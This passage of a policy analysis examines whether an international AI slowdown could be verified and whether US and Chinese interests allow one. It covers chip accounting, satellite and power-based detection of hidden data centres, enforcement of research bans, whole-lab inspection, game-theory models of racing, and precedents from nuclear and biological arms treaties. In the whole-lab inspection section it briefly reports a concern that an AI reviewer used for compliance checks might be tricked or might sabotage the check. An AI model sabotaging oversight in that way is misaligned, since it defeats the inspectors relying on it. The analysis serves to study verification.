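At the site in the example, inspectors with physical access could probably soon detect a large, sustained training run using slow connections, power meters and regular visits. They could not yet rule out a small one, and they would struggle to do either without learning things the host wants to keep secret.

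### A trial that could settle the question

Baker and colleagues call for pilot projects and for experts to try to defeat the methods. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has set a modest precedent for protecting secrets during checks. It worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that used security features in chips to run confidential safety tests.

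A more decisive trial would take place at a working data centre, with American and Chinese specialists on both sides. The site could run an older model, so that a leak would do little harm. A host team would secretly train models at times it chose, disguising the work however it liked. Inspectors would have to say when training had taken place, using only the evidence that a real agreement would allow. Meanwhile, another team would try to use the inspection equipment to steal a secret that the host had planted in the model's files.

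The sampling formula also gives the size of such a trial. Inspectors who caught 95% of hidden runs would have a 0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 5% chance of catching 59 in a row, so a perfect score over 59 runs would be good evidence that their true rate was at least 95%, for disguises like those in the trial. The teams would also need long periods with no hidden training to count false alarms, and would have to agree beforehand on how many false alarms and how much leaked information would count as failure.

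## Whether hidden projects and banned research can be found

Inspectors who caught every hidden run in such a trial could still miss a data centre that nobody had told them about. In the late 1980s, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors checked the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared but failed to detect a secret weapons programme. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) attributes this failure partly to the agency's heavy reliance on inspecting known facilities.

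A secret AI project may be even harder to find than a secret bomb programme. It needs no rare material like uranium, its chips fit into ordinary buildings, and its researchers can carry their best ideas in their heads. Better methods also keep reducing the number of chips it needs. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the tasks that a limit on compute would involve: monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding old, undeclared ones. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

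### How long a hidden site would need

The time a hidden site needs to train a banned model depends on the size of the training run, the number of chips, their speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they reach in practice:

time = training threshold ÷ (chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Take a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation:

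10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Ten thousand chips is a small number by the industry's standards. The American research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The run takes longer with fewer chips, but a government could still finish it within a year with only about 800. The table combines these times with Koopmanschap and Barten's description of what each site would look like from outside.

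| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 7.9 years |

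### Accounting for every chip

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Almost all advanced chips come from a few factories. Several small sites can train one model together, so inspectors could not count on finding a single large site. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already track new chips from those factories to declared sites, and could halt production if tracking failed. Governments would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

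The difficulty lies with chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it has traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Its researchers have identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, although they looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of the remaining chips to their owners, but that about a million would still be missing. If 1% of those were in one place, it would have the 10,000 chips in the example. To rule out such a site by accounting alone, inspectors would have to balance the world's books to within

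10,000 ÷ 20,200,000 ≈ 0.05%

More chips than that fail in ordinary use. At an American supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators replaced about 0.45% of their chips each year because of faults. A country could report working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere, so inspectors would need to see the chips reported as broken.

Avellar and Grunewald write about American export controls but expect their methods to help with international agreements too. Officials could follow a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records, then visit the buildings where the chips should be. Inspectors could be deceived on these visits. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the group put manufacturer's labels and serial numbers on dummy servers that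 stood in for the real ones, and that one of the accused posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines work and that their guides are who they claim to be.

They also propose random returns, in which an official picks a serial number and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office. As with the sampling of records, 300 requests would probably expose a company that had smuggled 1% of its chips abroad. Random returns would be less useful for a treaty, because a prompt return shows only that the chip was in the right country. A government hiding chips at home could remove the requested chip from its secret site and mail it.

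### What satellites and electricity records can show

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment at a large site is hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents might cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers on a building that small stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

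Infrared images can show the heat from a data centre. But Baker and colleagues warn that searchers would struggle to find one that was underwater or had strong security. A government could also build a secret room inside a declared data centre, where extra heat would attract little attention.

Electricity records could also help find data centres, since these draw roughly the same power day and night while most offices do not. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Inspectors could visit all of those, although the estimate probably misses some in China. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines. A hidden site of 0.1 megawatts would blend in with millions of ordinary businesses. A government could also generate its own power, or tell the electricity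 company not to disclose the site's use.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. If a government did try to hide one, outsiders could not rule out a site of between 10,000 and 100,000. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

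Whether such a gap matters depends on the limit. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the MIRI treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about seven hours, but would need more than nine months to reach 10<sup>27</sup>, the limit in two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A higher limit is much easier to police from outside, but it protects people only if models below it are safe.

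### Insiders and intelligence agencies

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) judges that whistleblowers and intelligence work would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Governments could model rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. They could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might matter more than money to someone in an authoritarian state.

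Intelligence agencies could watch for leading researchers disappearing from public life. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, few enough that a government would struggle to recruit many of the best unnoticed. Intercepting a hidden site's internet traffic would reveal less, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from an underground site's fans and compressors, but someone has to place the sensors nearby, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding an unknown one.

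### Better methods shrink the hidden site

All the times above assume that methods stay the same. In February 2026, Anson Ho estimated in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a factor of 2 to 6, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. Ho explains that companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and that most studies leave out much of the progress in post-training.

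The next table shows how long a hidden site would need, two years from now, to match a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today.

| H100-equivalents | Today's methods | Gains of 2 times a year | Gains of 10 times a year | Gains of 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 7 days | 7 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 72 days | 3 days | 3 hours |
| 100 | 7.9 years | 2 years | 29 days | 28 hours |

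Efficiency gains also limit how long satellites would remain useful. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations today. To train it within a year, a government would have to hide about 79,000 H100-equivalents, which would be difficult. Once better methods had cut the requirement by a factor of 7.9, it could use 10,000, about the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. At Ho's best guess, that would take

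ln(7.9) ÷ ln(10) ≈ 0.9 years

At a factor of 2 a year it would take three years, and at 50 about six months.

Small projects may benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger training runs. For runs of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the gain over ten years may have been only about 20 times, compared with thousands at the frontier. This reduces the concern about hobbyists more than the concern about a government planning a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

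Growth in the number of chips adds to the problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper by an economist, models a pause during which both countries keep installing chips. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a rival that had stopped. Two years later it would need less than six months, so the rival would have less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond. These numbers are illustrative and assume that compute doubles every six months. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, so the time available may shrink more slowly. Governments could avoid much of this effect by limiting chip production during the pause.

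### Models that anyone can download

The best open-weight models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. According to *The Closing Window*, a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. A limit on training would therefore leave in place the capabilities of models released before the limit began. Even if a company has never released a model, nobody knows how to prove to another government that the company has deleted every copy.

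A hidden project could also start from a released model instead of training one from nothing. At 40% utilisation, the 16 H100-equivalents that the MIRI draft lets people keep outside declared sites would reach its limit for such further training in

10<sup>23</sup> ÷ (16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 181 days

Their owner could thus break the rule in six months without using any chip that had to be in a declared site. The project could save more compute by distilling a released model. In an early example from Ho, a distilled language model kept 97% of the original's ability and took 3% of the compute to train.

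Released models could also help with the research itself by writing code and running experiments. Governments that may one day want a limit would therefore have to restrict the release of dangerous models before anyone published one, and their chance to do so shrinks as open-weight models improve.

### Enforcing a ban on research

A ban on research would slow the efficiency gains, if governments could enforce it. Scher, who also led the work on MIRI's draft treaty, cites a study of the improvements used in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these improvements with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or about 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The draft treaty would allow private ownership of that much hardware, and developers would have to report only experiments at least ten times that size. Limits on chips would therefore do little to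 stop the early stages of research.

Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce a ban, and sorts them by target.

| Target | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Investigators may not know whom to question |
| Known AI developers | Resident auditors, automated review of code, research plans filed in advance | Inspectors have to be sure they are seeing all the code |
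| Declared chips | Review of training methods, checks on what AI models are working on | Hidden chips escape them |
| The spread of models and methods | Better security, limits on building AI that can do research | A valuable idea can be short enough to memorise |

Reviewing training methods is one of the most promising measures. An idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, so a secret team would eventually want a big cluster to test and use its discoveries. If inspectors checked the code of every large training run on declared chips for unfamiliar methods, the team could not use those chips and would need a large hidden site, which satellites or chip records might reveal.

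The law would also deter people. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion, to a tenth of their former rate, satellites in the earlier example would remain useful for nine years instead of 0.9. This estimate is probably too hopeful, because scientists working secretly for a government would not fear prosecution.

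Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do most of the research. A project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any scientists, so inspectors would have few people to interview and few people might reveal the project. Scher would allow international inspectors to search suspicious sites, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Members of the convention cannot refuse such a search, but none has ever requested one. This may be because an accusation damages relations and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

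### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments could enforce a slowdown now by using human inspectors instead of new devices. They propose placing American inspectors inside China's leading AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside America's. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Most AI companies already keep such records.

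This access would let inspectors read the code and the list of running jobs, so they could check rules that sensors cannot, such as a ban on using AI to improve AI. Choussat and Khoja would have inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute. They suggest that inspectors could also limit how long AI agents work by themselves and measure how much post-training improves a model.

Choussat and Khoja are largely right that inspectors need no new technology to check companies they can enter. But people could not read everything that thousands of employees and AI agents write, so Choussat and Khoja suggest using AI to search it, possibly the company's own. Scher warns that a company might trick an AI reviewer, or that the reviewer might sabotage the check. To find secret laboratories, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip records, satellite images and electricity use. They think an audit of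 the main suppliers would let both countries confidently count the chips that exist. It would not show where each chip had gone, and Koopmanschap and Barten's million missing chips suggest that tracing chips is harder than counting them.

Inspecting a whole lab would expose its secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that companies cannot keep their secrets anyway, since employees change jobs, publish research and talk to one another, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. This is only partly convincing. Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale, which they probably would not need to do if they already knew everything important, so inspections could still reveal useful secrets to rivals.

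A rough calculation shows what a leading country could lose. Suppose foreign inspectors took home methods six months ahead of their own country's. With efficiency gains of 10 times a year, those methods would be worth as much as multiplying that country's compute by

10<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 3.2

With gains of 2 times a year, the factor would be 1.4, and with gains of 50 times, it would be about 7. The lagging country could do little with the new methods while the slowdown lasted. If the agreement collapsed, however, its inspectors would still know what they had read. The leader could limit the damage by keeping the model files out of their reach, because Choussat and Khoja's inspectors need to read code and records but not to copy models.

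### What inspectors saw under the arms treaties

Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors spent decades counting each other's nuclear weapons. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and watched each other do it. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and its 2010 successor limited long-range weapons. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

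This is good evidence that rivals can let inspectors into sensitive sites to count large objects. It is stronger evidence for counting chips than for inspecting whole labs, because an AI company's code is more like a warhead's design than a warhead under its cover, and neither treaty let inspectors read designs.

The INF Treaty also had a problem with undeclared weapons. In 1990, East Germany revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had supplied them before signing the treaty and had not declared them, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. A few dozen missiles made little difference to two countries with thousands of nuclear weapons, but a single hidden data centre could matter a great deal if it produced the first superintelligence. Countries also have to test new missiles in flight, where satellites and radar can detect them, while a developer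 can test an AI model indoors.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen without inspections. It bans the development and production of germ weapons, but a country that suspects cheating can only consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Negotiators later spent six years on a system of inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, saying it would expose commercial and defence secrets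 without catching cheats.

The Soviet case is a warning against relying on whistleblowers, because many people kept the secret for a long time, and an AI project could employ far fewer people. Like missiles, large training runs need bulky equipment from a few factories, so governments have a reasonable chance of enforcing a limit on them if the limit is high enough. AI research is more like biology, where the same laboratory can do permitted and forbidden work and most of what matters is knowledge.

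### Tests that could settle the question

A worldwide count of AI chips would be the cheapest way to check for hidden projects. Chip designers, server makers and cloud companies could give their sales and scrap records to a joint auditor, who would ask to see a random sample of the chips. A large secret training run would be unlikely if only a few thousand chips were missing, but if hundreds of thousands were, governments would have to rely on their intelligence services to find them.

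Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody has established the smallest site that a combination of methods could detect. Willing governments could test this by hiding working clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, some in factories or underground with their own power, and paying independent teams to find them.

Two allied countries could try whole-lab inspection first. After a few months, engineers who had never worked at the inspected company would interview the inspectors and try to reproduce the company's methods. Any resulting improvement in the engineers' own training runs would be a direct measure of the secrets lost through inspection.

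A skilled team could spend a year trying to make the best open-weight models more capable with 16 H100s, working in a secure building under the rules a treaty would impose on everyone else. If the team made a model much more capable, the MIRI draft's limit on private clusters would be too high. If it made little progress, governments could worry less about small hidden sites and concentrate on large ones.

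## Whether governments' interests allow an agreement

Even perfect inspections would be useless if governments preferred to race. Before signing an agreement, each government would compare what it could gain if both sides held back, what it could gain by cheating, and what it would lose if the other side cheated. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to separate these considerations.

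### A game with two countries

Suppose two equally matched countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The table shows what each choice is worth to the country making it, before counting any risk of catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 0 |
| Race | 10 | 3 |

Each government gets 6 if both hold back and 3 if both race. But each does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 10 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one AI companies face.

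Now suppose that if either country races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, such as loss of control, that costs each of them 20. Racing alone is then worth 10 − 20*p*, while mutual restraint is still worth 6. The two are equal when *p* is 0.2:

10 − 20 × 0.2 = 6

The game is still a prisoner's dilemma below that level. Above it, a country that expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

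Restraint is possible in a stag hunt, but not certain. If the other country is going to race anyway, the danger exists whatever one does, and racing is still worth 3 points more than holding back. A government therefore needs some confidence in its rival. In this game it should hold back only if it puts the chance that the other will do the same above

3 ÷ (20*p* − 1)

With a 25% risk of catastrophe, it would have to be 75% confident. With a 50% risk, 33% would be enough.

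Inspections make cheating less attractive. Let *d* be the probability that inspectors catch cheating early, after which both countries race. Cheating is then worth 10 − 7*d* − 20*p*, and is no longer worthwhile when this value falls below 6.

| Risk of catastrophe if anyone races | Chance of early detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 0% | 57% |
| 5% | 43% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 15% | 14% |
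| Above 20% | None |

For each extra percentage point of risk that a government believes in, the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating falls by almost three percentage points. If it believes the risk is above 20%, inspections would no longer be needed to remove the temptation to cheat, but they would still help each side trust that the other was holding back.

The two governments may estimate the risk differently. If the United States put it at 5% and China at 15%, China would need a 43% chance of catching American cheating, while the United States would need a 14% chance of catching Chinese cheating. The more sceptical government would have to accept the closer inspection, which it would probably resent.

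### How much depends on the numbers

Changing the payoffs can reverse the result. A loss of 20 from a catastrophe seems low for human extinction. If the loss were 100, the prisoner's dilemma would end at a risk of 4%. But AI progress might bring benefits so large that racing together would be worth 7 rather than 3. Neither country would then want an agreement unless the risk was above 5%, however good the inspections were.

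The game also assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If a second racer added more than 15 percentage points to the risk, a country would do better to stop even if its rival continued.

Much of the academic argument is about which payoffs are realistic. *Against racing to AGI* gives mutual restraint a value of 5 and racing alone only 3, which makes the game a stag hunt even without inspections. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to cause great-power conflict and loss of control. They too conclude that the main obstacle is trust. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND find that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from AI with the wrong aims exceeds the advantage of being first. These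 results show that an agreement could serve both countries' interests, but they depend on payoffs that the authors chose by judgement, and a government could reasonably choose different ones.

### Models with more detail

The best-known formal model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams, each with some level of ability, choose how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score, its ability minus its precautions, builds the first powerful AI. The fewer precautions that team took, the more likely a disaster is.

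Their formulas give the following risks when skipping every precaution is worth as much as the whole range of ability between teams.

| Teams | How bad a rival's success is | Risk if nobody knows anyone's ability | Risk if everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | As bad as a disaster | 50% | 67% |
| Five | As bad as a disaster | 80% | 83% |
| Two | Half as bad | 0% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams helps a great deal, and extra competitors make things worse. More surprisingly, information about rivals' progress can also make things worse. A team that knows it is close behind can see that cutting corners might win the race, and the leader has to cut corners in response.

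The teams in this model cannot make agreements, so its result doesn't necessarily count against inspections. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that keep watching and responding to each other, and reaches the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In its model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and the danger grows as the more capable company gets further ahead of that research. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research.

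If the danger is low, the companies race no matter how quickly they can discover cheating, because both earn more when both race than when both pace. If the danger is intermediate, pacing can last as long as each company discovers the other's cheating soon enough. A company that can hide its internal models for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. If the danger is high, pacing can last no matter how late they discover cheating, because a race would harm the cheating company too much.

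When safety research moves faster, companies give up less by pacing, so pacing becomes possible at a lower level of danger. In the simplest version of the model, with profit figures from Fudenberg and Koh's examples, pacing becomes possible at a disaster rate of 0.5 per unit of time if safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development, and at 0.1 if it moves at 90% of that speed. Funding safety research may therefore make an agreement easier to reach, as well as making AI safer. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for companies, but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

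### What inspectors could learn

The two-country game leaves out the security risk of being monitored. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a country is keeping its promise, but not so much that their own government could use the knowledge to win a war or an arms race. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides cannot make a deal, even though it would save both of them money.

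Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The security office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors to stay alive rather than to hide weapons. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

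Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors inside them could have checked whether countries were obeying a limit. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

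Governments can sometimes design inspections that verify compliance while limiting what they reveal. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on the same terms. The INF Treaty became possible after both sides settled for more limited inspections, which included the use of a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

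Like a battleship, a giant data centre for frontier AI is large and takes a long time to build. But its chips, like aircraft, can be switched from permitted to forbidden work, and this takes only minutes. A limit on building new data centres would therefore need fewer inspectors than a limit on research. Coe and Vaynman also expect governments that keep more secrets to find inspections harder to accept, which here applies most to China.

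Suppose inspections in the two-country game gave a country secrets worth 2 extra points if it later broke the agreement. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the detection rate needed to deter cheating would rise from 29% to 57%. More intrusive inspections are useful only if they improve detection by more than this increase in the required rate.

### What the two governments want

American officials have given two different reasons for refusing to slow down. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post of 14 September in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. This amounts to denying that the risk is large. Six days earlier, according to the Center for American Progress, Bessent had said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". A government in a stag hunt, which would pause if it trusted China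 to do the same, could say this while taking the danger very seriously, but so could a government that wanted to keep its lead and preferred to blame China.

The Chinese Communist Party's interest in political control gives its leaders a reason to fear any AI system they cannot command, wherever it was built. It also gives them a reason to keep foreigners out of computers that may run censorship and surveillance. American inspectors looking for a hidden training run could learn how the party watches its citizens, much as inspectors in Iraq could learn how Saddam Hussein's guards worked. Beijing might therefore accept limits on AI more readily than inspections.

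Military planners want better tools for hacking, intelligence and targeting, which makes governments more eager to win an AI race and more afraid of losing it. The same general-purpose model can provide all of these tools, so a treaty that limited only weapons would leave much of the military advantage in place, while a limit on frontier models would also affect hospitals and software companies. Both countries have nuclear weapons, however, so the loser of an AI race might still be able to defend itself, and generals have less need to win the more confident they are of that.

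In theory, companies have weaker reasons than governments to avoid a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company loses only its future profits in a disaster, whereas a government should also count its citizens' lives. Yet in 2026 the heads of leading American companies asked for a slowdown and their government refused. The executives may believe the risk is larger than the government does, though a shared slowdown might also protect their companies from new competitors.

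AI companies' investments still give them a reason to oppose a long halt. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that soon after the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, critics of a ban pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence and its investments of more than $53 billion. Companies that have spent such sums need rising revenue to repay investors, and a long halt would threaten that growth even if they could keep selling their existing models.

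The idea of a race also helps companies argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* presents evidence that Americans have misread China's priorities in AI. If Beijing cares more about using AI throughout its economy than about building superintelligence first, it has less to gain from cheating on an agreement than Washington fears.

American public opinion favours caution. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll was by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay by a philosophy teacher, cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. These polls probably overstate support for a treaty, because people might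 answer differently if a slowdown meant letting China catch up. Chinese citizens cannot vote out leaders who ignore them, so public concern in China matters mainly if it threatens order.

Leaders also have personal interests. After the May summit, Liu (2026) judged in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* that Trump wanted visible successes while Xi wanted time and recognition. Forlini reports that Altman tried to appeal to both men by suggesting that a deal on AI safety could win them the Nobel Peace Prize. These motives do not necessarily lead to limits on AI, because modest steps such as an incident channel already give Trump something to announce and Xi equal standing, with both giving up almost nothing.

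### Whether the leader or the follower gains more

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before each country preferred to pause. In their model, winning a race brings a 15% chance of catastrophe, while pausing removes the danger. If the winner takes everything, and the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, their formulas give these thresholds, as multiples of the value of winning safely.

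| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The leader pauses when a catastrophe costs | 0.4 times the prize | 4.3 times the prize |
| The follower pauses when a catastrophe costs | 2.8 times the prize | 13.4 times the prize |

On these figures, a pause suits the leader much better than the follower, because the leader would probably still win after a pause, while the follower would give up its best chance of overtaking. If the harm from a catastrophe were between 0.4 and 2.8 times the value of the prize, the leader would pause if the follower did too. But the follower would race if the leader paused, so both would race. Chinese strategists seem to reason in a similar way. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says in *MAD problem* that they generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior country, partly because of the "unequal treaties"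 that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century.

A follower would be more willing to pause if it could share the benefits. If the loser still received 30% of the prize, the follower's threshold in the first column would fall from 2.8 to about 1.7, and the leader's would fall to zero. China's request for wider access to AI could therefore be part of a bargain. But the follower would have to believe that a country with superintelligence would keep its promise to share.

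Real freezes also differ from the pause in this model because other things keep changing during them. A country has a reason to keep racing if it expects to gain ground, and to stop if it expects to fall further behind. Anthropic thinks export controls could widen the American lead to between one and two years, which would make an immediate freeze attractive to China. If Chinese factories are about to catch up in chips, a freeze would suit the United States, provided it also covered chip production. The prospects for an agreement are worst if both governments expect to gain ground.

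Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. The leader gives up its lead so that its rival has less reason to rush, but it accepts this only if the danger is high enough and safety research is not too far behind. Trump's statements about winning suggest that the US government is far from accepting such terms.

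### Whether a visible accident would change minds

An accident would be the quickest way to convince officials in both countries of the danger. But Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects that even serious accidents would not stop a race once it has begun. Tan argues that each side would keep going because the winner still takes everything, while a catastrophe would do the same harm to a country whether it rushed or waited, and so doesn't affect its decision.

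The same thing happens in the two-country game when a government is certain that its rival will race. Tan's conclusion depends on that certainty. If governments can talk, inspect and reverse their decisions, each may become less certain that the other will keep racing, and then the size of the danger matters again. If an accident raised both governments' estimate of the risk from 10% to 25%, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, but each would still need to be 75% confident that the other would not race. They could build that confidence faster if they had already prepared inspections and a draft agreement.

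An accident could also make racing more attractive. The July breach of Hugging Face alarmed many people, but a military planner could see it as a demonstration of a useful weapon. Chinese leaders might conclude that American companies are careless and need restraint, without accepting limits on Chinese companies.

The July incidents are modest evidence for Tan's view. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training their new models but largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. Two months later, the governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel but no limits. However, nobody had been hurt, so a deadly accident might have a much larger effect. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by the Center, thinks honest evidence from the American side could influence China a lot. A detailed briefing on the breach would be an easy way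 to test this.

### Forecasts and signs of a change

Analysts mostly predicted the outcome of the September summit correctly. Forlini reported on 15 September that experts thought a slowdown agreement unlikely. On 21 September, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement, and a day later Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, saw an opening only for narrower cooperation. Each forecast concerned a single meeting, so their accuracy is weak evidence about the next few years. After the summit, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University gave a longer-lasting reason for doubt when she told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing.

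Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, the new AI safety institutes and President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order. This evidence is out of date, because Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and has since opposed a slowdown.

Promises to keep AI under human control would be weak evidence that interests had shifted, since leaders can make them without giving anything up. Sacrifices would be more convincing. Beijing could stop a Chinese company from releasing a profitable open-weight model because officials doubted that people could control it. Washington could publicly offer to stop large training runs if China did the same under inspection, which would show whether Bessent's objection was really about Chinese behaviour. The clearest sign would be either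 government letting the other's specialists into a working data centre, because it would be risking its own secrets to learn whether an agreement could work.

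## What official talks have covered since 2023

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI in at least five meetings since November 2023, and officials held talks on it in Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2026. The two countries have not issued a joint statement on AI. Each government publishes its own summary of a meeting, called a readout, and officials also speak to journalists. A promise in both readouts is fairly good evidence of an agreement, but a promise in only one may just be something that side wanted. Remarks to journalists are weaker evidence still, because officials usually choose their words less carefully in interviews.

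### From California to Geneva

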